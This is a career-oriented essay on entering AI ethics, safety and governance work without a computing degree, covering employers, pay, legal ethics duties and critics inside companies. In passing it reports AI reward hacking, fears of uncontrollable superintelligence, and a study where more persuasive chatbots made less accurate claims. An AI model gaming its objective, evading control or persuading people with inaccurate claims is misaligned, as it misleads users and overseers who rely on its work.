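# Entering AI ethics and safety work from outside computer science, and whether critics can work inside technology companies

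## The kinds of work, employers and critics

AI governance is the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of making them. Much of that work doesn't require a computing degree. Lawyers draft and interpret the rules, social scientists study how AI systems affect the people subject to them, philosophers argue about which harms matter and who is responsible for them, and organisers and journalists put pressure on companies and legislatures.

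Most of the concerns that governance tries to address come from two neighbouring fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics, which companies usually call responsible AI, deals with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lack of accountability. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A lawyer working in governance might do AI ethics by challenging a hiring tool for marking down disabled applicants, or AI safety by drafting a rule that makes companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

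### Ethics and safety as separate communities

Newcomers often think "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean nearly the same thing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought so until he took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

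*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI ethics and AI safety back to technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies (research on how societies shape their technologies). It dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people escaping control and ending humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns its score without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics drew on critical theory and applied ethics, and its researchers began with systems already in use. If a lending model turns down too many Black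 applicants, a safety researcher tends to look for the badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the history of lending in the data and ask who chose the objective.

AI safety and AI ethics also had different funders and networks. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, gave AI safety its moral case and its main early donor, Open Philanthropy. Much of the early safety network met on a web forum, LessWrong. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Paul Christiano, later head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, posted there often, and that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly once ran a LessWrong reading group. Ethics researchers more often built their careers through doctorates and two academic conferences, FAccT and AIES, with smaller grants from universities, public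 agencies and progressive foundations.

Funding for both safety and ethics work has since changed. In *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc describes safety work as almost entirely dependent on two people's fortune, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates government money overtaking philanthropy to around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national programmes. Leclerc's description may still fit many of the nonprofits. In ethics, ten foundations announced the Humanity AI coalition in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years.

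The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, researchers who also worked on AI's social risks replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They use "scoping argument" for the complaint in the other direction, that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling an engineer what to change in the model.

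The distraction argument depends on the two fields competing for the same resources. That looks doubtful for philanthropic money, since the donors have largely been different people. The argument is more persuasive about the attention of legislators and the press, which is scarce.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the split. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations were within one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The communities are less separate than those figures suggest, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set had used the vocabulary of both fields. The sample also leaves out law reviews, policy reports and social science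 journals, where many people without a computing degree publish.

Relations between the two communities now vary a good deal from person to person. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, cited in *Studying People to Study AI*, find that they range from open confrontation, through ignoring each other and polite coexistence, to deliberate attempts at "critical bridging". The division still matters for someone choosing a career, because contacts and credentials earned in one community may count for little in the other.

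No sound census of the workforce exists. The usual method is to list organisations known for AI safety and estimate from their websites how many staff each has working on it. A September 2025 count using this method found roughly 1,100 full-time workers, a little under half of them in non-technical work such as policy research, regulation and advocacy. This is probably too low, because the count missed academics and company employees who work on safety without the label, and it included governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. For broad institutes, it relied on a guess about what share of the staff to include. It also included few ethics workers, meaning employees whose job is to bring ethical or safety concerns into a company's products and decisions, except those at AI developers.

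### Who employs them

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In about 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a review of AI governance careers that describes what these companies' policy teams do. Staff think through how people might misuse a model, draft internal rules, arrange for outsiders to test the model, and deal with governments. As regulation grows, more of the job becomes compliance. 80,000 Hours rates senior management and board seats as potentially the most influential positions, though few people can plan on getting one.

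People without computing degrees can also work at ordinary companies that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and retailers, which usually buy it from someone else. They might keep a register of where the company uses AI, negotiate what the supplier must disclose, write rules for staff, or handle complaints when automated decisions go wrong. Some of these companies now have dedicated ethics posts, while in others the privacy lawyer or risk department does the work. The 80,000 Hours list of six kinds of governance work has no heading for such companies because it focuses on catastrophic risks.

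Government work includes drafting bills for a legislator, enforcing consumer law, negotiating with other states and deciding what public agencies may buy. 80,000 Hours describes two main ways to build a career in government. Some people join at a junior level and work their way up. Others become known for their expertise in AI and move between government, think tanks, universities and industry, usually giving up some seniority to do so. People with no government experience can enter through policy fellowships, which are paid, temporary placements.

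Nonprofits and universities do much of the research, studying questions such as whether a proposed law would survive in court, what the public thinks, and how a treaty might work. In its review, 80,000 Hours reports several experts' warning that a lot of governance research may prove useless, and advises beginners against spending much more than a month on independent work without funding or real encouragement. It is also unenthusiastic about starting an academic career in the vague hope of doing important work later, though it thinks a tenured professor can use the position as a credible platform.

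Some nonprofits test models themselves. METR, which the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. METR's core work is technical, so its shortage doesn't show whether lawyers or social scientists are in demand.

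Campaign groups have changed most since the 80,000 Hours review, which found few openings in advocacy because no large public movement yet existed. By October 2026, pro-safety political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, were a major funding force in the US midterms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Such groups need organisers, lobbyists, fundraisers and writers.

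Hashim and Irwin's outlet, Transformer, belongs to the last group of employers, the news organisations. It covers only AI, and one issue that month reported on campaign-finance filings, a lawsuit by state attorneys general and a new government task force. Reading court filings and finding sources matter more for this kind of reporting than knowing how to train a model.

"Independent body" usually means a government institute, nonprofit, university group, campaign or news outlet that no AI company owns. Ownership alone is a weak test of independence. METR, for example, works closely with the companies whose models it evaluates.

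### Three kinds of critic

People who ask whether a critic can work inside a technology company often have different critics in mind.

Some critics object to a particular practice. For example, Transformer covered a lawsuit in which eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. An employee who shared that complaint might want stricter age checks, different answers to distressed teenagers, or a feature held back. OpenAI could make all these changes and remain recognisably the same company. So this critic can, at least in principle, work inside the company, but the job may not carry enough authority to get the changes made.

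Other critics think the company's whole project should not go ahead. Yudkowsky believes, according to Roytburg and Miller's summary, that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. Better testing does not answer that objection, and on this view competent work on the product brings extinction closer. Someone who holds this view could still take a job at the company to argue for stopping, or to limit the damage in the meantime, but would be working against the company's purpose. 80,000 Hours, which recommends company jobs to some of its readers, concedes that people with strong ties to the companies may find it hard to conclude that development should halt, or to campaign for it.

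A third group objects to the industry's concentration of power. Leading the Future, a political committee set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Making a chatbot safer does not reduce the influence that so few people have over lawmaking, and it may even help the chatbot sell and make the company bigger. An ethics job inside a company therefore does little to address these critics' objection, and a competition authority, a legislature or a campaign is a more natural employer for them. The inside role that does address it is organising fellow employees, because a company's power depends partly on their labour.

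These categories do not match the division between the safety and ethics communities. Many safety researchers object only to particular practices, and many ethics scholars object to the industry's power. The categories also do not determine where a person works, since some people who worry about the whole project work at AI companies. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people's ability to control it, as 金融界 reported.

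### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some of them to stay and argue when they could leave.

Hirschman held that the possibility of exit can either weaken or strengthen voice. It can weaken voice because people may leave instead of complaining. In his example, the most demanding parents at a public school move their children to private schools, and the officials lose their sharpest critics and may enjoy the quiet. Exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Loyalty matters most between these two cases, where it delays departure long enough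 for complaints to have some effect while the threat of leaving stays real.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* makes the second effect easier to see. It treats exit as a costly step that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing policy, and voice as members' ability to help set that policy. In a hypothetical case, a researcher will resign unless the company drops some practice. Replacing the researcher would cost $300,000 and dropping the practice would cost $100,000, so the company saves $200,000 by preventing the resignation. If management sets policy alone, it concedes just enough to keep the researcher and retains the saving, but if the researcher has a say, some of the saving goes to the researcher, perhaps as a further change in policy. Without a credible threat to resign, there would be no saving to share.

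The same comparison is discouraging for anyone who wants the whole project stopped. The company would lose its business by agreeing, and no single resignation would hurt it that much. Only resignations on a very large scale would outweigh that loss.

Hirschman originally treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that he and others had underrated voice, partly because the burden of speaking up can turn into a benefit. The assumption about exit also needs correcting for employees, since someone who resigns from an AI company may give up a salary, colleagues and unvested shares.

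Employees who leave an AI company also cannot exit as completely as customers who change brands of soap, because they still live with whatever the company releases. Hirschman described this problem with what economists call public goods and public evils, which reach everyone whether or not they belong to the organisation producing them.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, as one. A person can also stay and say nothing, or leave and speak. Founding a rival institution is a strong form of leaving and speaking, and founders can have different objections. Roytburg and Miller cite both the Distributed AI Research Institute and Safe Superintelligence as signs of a critique that the ethics and safety communities share. Timnit Gebru started the institute after leaving Google, to do research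 outside the large technology companies. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company trying to build superintelligence.

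## How lawyers enter

Which route into AI governance is open to a lawyer depends mostly on the kind of law that person already practises.

### From privacy and compliance into a company's AI team

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, made companies keep records of how they use personal data and assess risky uses in advance. Many companies therefore already had privacy lawyers, forms and review meetings when they began buying AI systems, and some added questions about AI to those forms.

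*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 survey of about 670 people in 45 countries. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%. IT departments had it in 17%, and ethics and compliance teams in 6%. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, and the company Credo AI published the report.

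The daily work is mostly review. At Boston Consulting Group, one of the companies in the IAPP report, staff make a first list of risks before an AI project starts. If the project goes ahead, specialists assess its security, data protection, legal and other risks, and record in a shared tool what the project team must do about each one. A council of senior executives oversees high-risk uses, such as those that may involve children. A lawyer in this process works out which laws apply, reads the supplier's contract, and writes down the conditions for approval.

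Only 10 of 671 respondents expected not to need more AI governance staff over the following year, but just 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Their AI governance budget was insufficient, according to 64% of respondents.

Both publishers also gain if employers believe there is a shortage. The IAPP sells training and certificates, including one for AI governance professionals, and Credo AI sells governance software. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, has a similar interest because it sells a privacy credential, but its State of Privacy 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals offers evidence against a shortage. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, and half of the respondents expected their budget to shrink within twelve months.

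These surveys don't strictly contradict each other. ISACA counted privacy staff, and some of them may have moved to new AI teams. A less encouraging explanation is that much of the AI work probably goes to privacy lawyers already on the payroll, leaving few vacancies for outsiders. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) suggests this, since over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond their existing job. More recent evidence gives no reason to expect a hiring boom. In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 people working in digital governance ranked a political turn away from governance among the ten most important risks to their field.

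People who do get these jobs earn good salaries. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, surveyed more than 1,600 people for the IAPP in March and April 2025. AI governance professionals in legal and compliance roles had an average base salary of $190,000, before bonuses, and the median for those roles in the technology sector was $205,000. Medians across all roles and sectors were lower: $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance, $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy, and $169,700 for those who did both. According to the IAPP, the middle half of North American respondents earned between $123,000 and $221,000, while the middle half of Europeans earned between $74,000 and $138,000. None of these figures are starting salaries.

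The IAPP also advertises that people with its AI governance certificate earn 26% more than people with no certificate. Kanthasamy and Jones concede that such figures don't prove the certificate raises pay. At least 77% of their respondents held some IAPP certificate, so the people without one are a small and perhaps unusual group. Experience probably matters more than the certificate for entering the field. The IAPP's case studies suggest that companies starting an AI governance programme often hire a manager from privacy or data management, so an ordinary privacy or technology-contracts job is a sensible first step.

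Vanderbilt Law School's *Navigating Different Paths to Legal Careers in AI and Technology Policy* describes the career of Dawn Maruna, who managed IT and taught people to use software before going to law school. She then practised insurance law, which involves a lot of contracts, and moved to in-house jobs where she drafted technology contracts and supported software developers. She is now a privacy lawyer at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company. "Our privacy team leads the AI governance for our company," she said at a 2025 symposium. The team's work covers the AI committee and its charter, company policies, staff training and the assessment of AI systems.

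Maruna moved from insurance to technology through contract drafting, and working with developers prepared her to govern what they build. But her years in IT gave her an advantage many lawyers lack, and law schools tend to invite speakers whose careers have worked out.

### Research institutes and drafting bills

The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, is a think tank that studies the legal problems AI raises and advises governments, nonprofits and companies. It hires at several levels, and its 2026 and 2027 notices offer these terms:

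| Post | Length | Pay | Typical entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer research fellow | 10 weeks | $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU | Law student, academic or practitioner; no AI research experience needed |
| Research scholar | One year | $100,000–$140,000; senior $125,000–$175,000 | Lawyer considering a career in the field |
| Research fellow | Permanent | $100,000–$121,000; senior $121,000–$154,000 | Lawyer with a strong research record |
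| Academic fellow | Two years | $130,000 | Aspiring US law professor |

Scholars and permanent fellows write papers and policy reports, comment on bills and regulations, and answer questions from governments and other clients. LawAI warns scholars on the EU track that clients may set the research agenda and want answers quickly. Applicants for the one-year post take a work test of about two hours, and applicants for LawAI's permanent post also do a paid trial of a day or more. Applicants who didn't attend a famous law school or haven't published much can use these tests to show their ability.

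Former summer fellows have gone on to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. LawAI doesn't publish how many went to each, or how many left the field, so applicants can't tell how typical these outcomes are. Applications for summer 2027 close on January 29.

LawAI consults for some companies, so a critic of the industry also has reason to check who its clients are. It promises its academic fellows that donors will not direct their research, that they can publish without approval, and that they can stay out of consulting altogether. It makes no such promises in its notices for the other three posts.

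Analysing bills is part of the work at LawAI, and some lawyers do it full time for a legislator or committee. If a legislator wants companies to test their most capable models before release, the drafter must decide how the bill identifies those models, whether a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer, which agency receives the results, and what happens to state laws on the same subject. A careless definition could exempt the companies the legislator meant to cover. An analyst at an institute looks in a published bill for such gaps, or for grounds on which a court might strike the law down.

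A junior legislative aide may not need a law degree, but committees usually want their counsel to have practised law. Sean Perryman, who spoke alongside Maruna, started as a litigator and then became a lawyer for the House of Representatives' oversight committee. He managed its technology subcommittee and ran what Vanderbilt calls Congress's first investigation into facial recognition. He later became Uber's global head of AI and fairness policy.

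Pay in Congress varies as well, because each House member sets staff salaries from an office allowance. In 2022 the Speaker set a minimum salary of $45,000. Institutes that support legislators tend to pay more. UC Law San Francisco advertises its *Senior Legal Research Scholar* position at $110,000 to $150,000, for work that includes helping Congress and government agencies. LawAI may exceed its usual salary range for someone with more than ten years of experience drafting model legislation or advising Congress on technology.

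### Regulators

Unlike researchers, regulators' lawyers have the legal power to demand information. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later. Lawyers at a regulator decide what to ask and on what legal basis. The company's lawyers work out what each question covers, gather the documents and check the answers, because under the Act the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers.

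The office is small but growing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. Days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that, if the budget allows, there will be about 40 contract posts in enforcement over 2027 for legal officers, paralegals, operations staff and technical specialists.

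The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a July notice for a legal officer, describes a job that involves investigating possible breaches, giving legal advice, and helping to write guidelines and codes of practice. Applicants need a law degree and experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law (two years with a master's degree, three with a bachelor's). That experience must include hands-on compliance monitoring, audits or investigations, so a policy researcher who has only written about the Act would not qualify. Applicants must also be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. Paralegals need a relevant diploma and two years' experience, but no law degree.

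The pay is modest next to company salaries. The Joint Research Centre's *Communication on Conditions of employment Contractual Agents 3b* (2023) sets the starting grade at 13 for legal officers with less than five years' qualification and experience. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists basic pay for that grade as €4,449 a month, or about €53,400 a year. Allowances for family or for moving abroad can raise the total, and staff pay an EU tax on their salary. The first contract lasts one year and can be renewed up to a total of six years, so most legal officers will need to plan their next job while they are there.

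### Litigation and counsel to campaigns

Some litigators bring cases for state attorneys general, such as the eight suing OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. Others represent injured people through private firms, or defend the companies. Lawyers bringing a case start by interviewing clients, preserving chat records, and working out how a chatbot fits an older legal category, such as a defective product. If the judge lets the case go forward, it enters discovery, where each side can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

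A litigator needs a licence to practise and usually some background in product liability, consumer protection or class actions. Technical knowledge can come later. Perryman compares learning about a technology to preparing to question an expert witness, which requires understanding enough to ask the right questions. State lawyers earn public salaries. Private firms that sue on behalf of injured people often work for a share of the money recovered, commonly around a third, and earn nothing from a case they lose.

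People in AI safety disagree about how much these lawsuits help. Supporters value the documents that discovery can uncover and the damage to a company's reputation. Sceptics reply that rich companies can absorb the losses, and that lawsuits push their staff towards defensive paperwork and away from thinking about whether a system is safe. A lawsuit's value also depends heavily on what the critic objects to, because courts mostly deal with injuries that have already happened. A lawsuit over a chatbot's treatment of a teenager helps critics of that practice much more than it helps someone worried about a future catastrophe.

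A lawyer for a campaign group mostly does work that has little to do with AI. In the US, a charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates, while a political committee may support or oppose them but must register and disclose its finances. The group's lawyer decides which part of the organisation can pay for an advertisement, checks its claims about a company for defamation, files requests for public records, and advises staff before a protest. Lawyers usually prepare for this job by working in election, nonprofit or media law. Pay depends on the group's donors, and a small group may buy a few hours from a law firm instead of employing a lawyer.

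### When the client is the company

A lawyer who joins an AI company hoping to change it takes on duties that engineers and policy staff do not have. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted with changes, a company lawyer's client is the company itself. This gives the lawyer grounds to oppose a chief executive who is harming the company, but not to put the public's interest ahead of the company's.

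Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information about their work for a client unless the client consents, the work itself implies permission, or an exception applies. This covers much more than private conversations with the client and can include a test result in an engineer's email. The duty continues after the lawyer stops working for the client.

Suppose a lawyer at an AI company learns that an executive plans to send a regulator false test results. If the lawyer knows this would break the law in a way that could be attributed to the company and is likely to injure it substantially, Rule 1.13 requires the lawyer to act in the company's interest, usually by taking the matter to more senior people and, if necessary, to the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, and the lawyer reasonably believes it is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially, the lawyer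 may disclose what is needed to prevent that injury, even where Rule 1.6 would forbid it. This permission does not cover information the lawyer gained while investigating the alleged violation for the company or defending the company against claims arising from it.

Under the exceptions in Rule 1.6, a lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whether or not anyone is breaking the law. Another exception covers crimes and frauds that cause serious financial harm, but only if the client has used the lawyer's services to commit them. Lawyers may also disclose information to get advice about their own duties, or to comply with a court order or other law.

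"Reasonably certain" is a difficult standard for AI safety. Under the official comment on Rule 1.6, the harm need not be immediate, and a present and substantial threat of later harm is enough. A company lawyer would have a strong case for disclosure after learning that a released model was giving someone working instructions for a poison attack. The case would be much weaker if the lawyer thought the company's next model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, however many lives were at stake.

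State versions can be stricter. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets lawyers disclose to prevent death or serious injury only when a criminal act is the likely cause. Its version of Rule 1.13 lets a lawyer go to the board and, if that fails, resign, but adds no permission to tell outsiders. Whistleblower statutes may protect some disclosures, but a lawyer has to check how those statutes interact with these duties before relying on them.

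Lawyers therefore have a stronger voice inside the company than most employees, but they are less free to speak outside it. Even after resigning, they usually can't explain in public what they saw. Rule 1.9 also bars them from representing someone against the company in a substantially related matter without its consent, so a few years in-house can limit a later career suing AI companies.

These rules are most useful to critics who think a practice is illegal. They offer little to those who object to the company's whole project or to the industry's power, because building a very powerful AI system or lobbying against regulation can be lawful. Even so, Rule 2.1 lets lawyers raise moral and social considerations when they give advice, so a lawyer can tell the board that a lawful plan is morally wrong. These professional duties generally don't cover the work of a law graduate in a policy job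 who gives no legal advice, although the company's ordinary confidentiality contract still applies.

### Training practising lawyers in AI safety

Some lawyers in AI safety argue that the field sends too many of its legal recruits into policy research and too few into jobs implementing laws. Once a law passes, privacy officers, compliance staff and in-house counsel decide what it means inside each company. Many of them know little about AI safety. In the IAPP and Credo AI survey, 49% of respondents named poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as an obstacle to governance. But these practitioners know how companies bend rules, which takes years to learn, so it may be quicker to teach them about AI safety than to teach safety enthusiasts how companies work.

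The usual reply is that company lawyers are as constrained as other employees. The precedent of data protection officers is discouraging. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint one, who must report to the highest level of management and take no instructions on how to do the job. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities examined how this was working and collected more than 17,000 responses. They found that some officers lacked resources or expertise, had conflicts of interest, or could not report directly to top management. Even officers without these problems can only advise. Low standing may also be a problem. In the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), half of digital governance professionals thought senior leaders did not appreciate how their role could help the organisation grow.

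Another objection is that if dangerous AI arrives soon, only the decisions of a few frontier companies will matter, and most compliance lawyers work elsewhere. Supporters of training answer that lawyers for banks, telecoms companies and other large customers can advise them to buy safer systems, which would move money towards more careful developers. That would work only if customers can tell which systems are safer and are willing to pay for them.

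The objections are strong reasons to doubt that training alone will change how companies behave, because knowledge doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a product. They apply less to training lawyers who already have some leverage, such as a regulator who can demand documents or a customer's counsel who can refuse to sign a contract. Training could also matter inside frontier companies, because Rule 1.13 requires lawyers to act only on violations they know about, and a lawyer who can't follow a safety evaluation may not realise that the company is misreporting it.

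## How social scientists and philosophers enter

Unlike lawyers, social scientists and philosophers have no licence that reserves some work for them, so they compete with engineers as well as each other for most jobs in AI governance. Employers often hire them for a research method, such as interviewing users or running a survey experiment, and care less about which department taught it.

### Jobs and disciplines

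Anthropologists have worked in technology companies for more than forty years. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people trying to use a new photocopier. Xerox's engineers had designed the machine's help system around the steps they expected users to take, and the films showed people getting stuck when they did something else. User researchers at AI companies do much the same work today. They watch people use a product, interview them, and explain to the engineers what went wrong.

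Getting such a job can depend more on acquaintances than on thesis topic. E'lana Jordan finished a doctorate in 2018 on water scarcity in Colombia and became resident anthropologist at Google. According to a profile from Stanford, a friend saw the opening and put Jordan in touch with a researcher on the team, who explained the job and the application. Publications can also attract employers. In an article for the American Sociological Association, a sociologist describes hearing from a Facebook recruiter shortly after winning a prize for a paper. But research jobs at technology companies often have little to do with AI governance. The sociologist Rebecca Rasch, the guest on Alumni Aloud's *Sociology at Amazon (feat. Rebecca Rasch)*, joined a team that studies diversity and inclusion.

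Some companies also have research groups whose staff publish papers and advise product teams. A sociologist in one of these groups might study how a dataset was created or how nurses use a hospital's risk scores. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, has written about whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree.

Economists measure how AI affects work. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude models by task, using a US government list of what people in each occupation do. This shows which tasks people use Claude for, but not whether employers then hire fewer people. To find that out, an economist has to compare similar firms or workers with and without the technology.

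Political scientists can do similar work in government institutes. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and university researchers published an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults that tested whether chatbots can change political opinions. Participants gave their view on an issue before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Designing an experiment like this takes training in survey methods that few engineers have.

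Think tanks hire from all these disciplines for policy analysis. An economist might estimate what a testing requirement would cost small developers, while a political scientist works out which legislators and agencies would have to support it.

The newest job is writing the rules that guide a model's behaviour. Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot is lying when it plays a character in a story and denies being an AI, and whether it should mention a worrying medical fact the user didn't ask about. Philosophers have practice with questions like these because they spend much of their training testing principles against awkward cases.

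### What employers wanted in 2020–22

The most detailed evidence on what employers ask for is now several years old. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022 and added advertisements from mailing lists. They kept 79 advertisements from companies and nonprofits, and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Most of the advertisements fell into seven roles:

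| Role | Advertisements | Main work | What employers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, safety, privacy and explaining models' outputs | Usually a PhD in computer science or a related field |
| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency | Usually a bachelor's degree in a quantitative field |
| Engineer | 8 | Building tools that check for bias and safety problems | Experience in software and machine learning |
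| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assessing impacts, advising on policy, linking teams | A PhD in just over half; basic programming |
| Manager | 7 | Bringing ethics into products, or running a company programme | Industry experience; a technical degree where the advertisement named a field |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting policy and dealing with regulators | Knowledge of law and policy; familiarity with AI |
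| Director | 4 | Setting strategy for the whole company | Experience of leading teams |

More than half of the advertisements, 42 of the 79, were for technical researchers, data scientists and engineers, who could build or test models.

The 14 advertisements for researchers in law, philosophy and social science were also demanding. Employers wanted basic programming, data analysis and data visualisation, and a few wanted more advanced machine learning. The advertisements also asked for people who knew qualitative and quantitative methods, understood current regulation, and could get research, product, policy and legal teams to work together. Few people have all these skills, and interviewees told Rismani and Moon that such candidates were very difficult to recruit.

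The people who held the jobs had narrower backgrounds. They often specialised in one or two disciplines and had learned to work with colleagues from others. Three of the five managers had studied non-technical subjects such as philosophy, media studies and policy, taught themselves about AI ethics, and worked in industry for some time before taking the job. Many interviewees had created their own role or were the first to fill it, so a social scientist already inside a company probably had a better chance than one answering an advertisement.

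These interviews are weaker evidence of how open the field was to newcomers, because Rismani and Moon found some interviewees through their own contacts and spoke only to people who had got in. The three they interviewed from law, philosophy and social science research roles also had rather mixed training. One had a master's in sociotechnical systems, another had one in cognitive systems, and the third had combined law with statistics.

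### What has changed since 2022

Rismani and Moon stopped collecting job advertisements eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the roles they list involves writing rules for a model's behaviour. The closest match was one advertisement for a safety specialist who would test language models for failures. The UK AI Security Institute, which now employs social scientists, did not yet exist.

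Companies have also added AI governance to existing jobs. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 US advertisements for privacy jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, and found that employers often combine privacy work with AI accountability, risk management and compliance. Because the sample contains only privacy jobs, it can't show whether separate ethics posts have become rarer. But the result fits the IAPP's finding that privacy staff have taken on extra duties, and it is discouraging for a sociologist with no compliance experience.

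Expertise in ethics alone may not have appealed strongly to employers. *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (2024) compared the skills recruiters in the AI industry wanted with those students learned on AI degrees, and found that ethics was among the skills in less demand. The study covered AI jobs in general, so demand could well be higher in governance teams.

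### Alex Hanna

Alex Hanna is a sociologist who also has a degree in computer science and mathematics, according to DAIR's *Alex Hanna*. For her doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, finished in 2016, she built a machine-learning system to identify protests and code information about them. She then became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and two years later joined Google to develop technical courses. In 2019, PyData's *Alex Hanna* described her as working on machine-learning teaching at Google Cloud. She then moved to Google's Ethical AI team as a researcher.

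In Digital Alchemy's *Alex Hanna on Combating AI Injustice*, Hanna says she turned towards ethics because she realised that this kind of computational work could support existing power structures, and thought it needed more critical perspectives. In an interview reprinted in Hunter College's *End of Semester Inspiration*, she said that leaving academia was still a hard decision because she had to change her idea of what kind of researcher she was.

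At Google, Hanna used sociology to study where data comes from. Engineers often receive a dataset as a file to download, but Hanna looked at the hundreds or thousands of decisions behind it, including who labelled the data, who paid for it, and what the researchers' universities and governments wanted. Her colleagues tended to respond to problems by writing code or collecting more data, and part of her job was to argue that some problems had social causes and needed broader solutions. She told the interviewer that working through this resistance was rewarding and that she was thriving.

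UW–Madison Sociology's *Alex Hanna (Ph.D. ’16) Named One of 100 Brilliant Women in AI* announced that interview in December 2020. Hanna resigned in February 2022, after Google had dismissed both leaders of her team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In her resignation letter, included in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022), she wrote that she was tired, and that senior managers had yelled at her and her colleagues for pointing out harm the company's products were causing. She also wanted to work with Gebru again, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Two of Google's Ethical AI Staffers Leave to Join Ousted Colleague's Institute*. The contrast with the interview is a reason to treat people's public statements about a current employer with caution, especially statements made to their old university.

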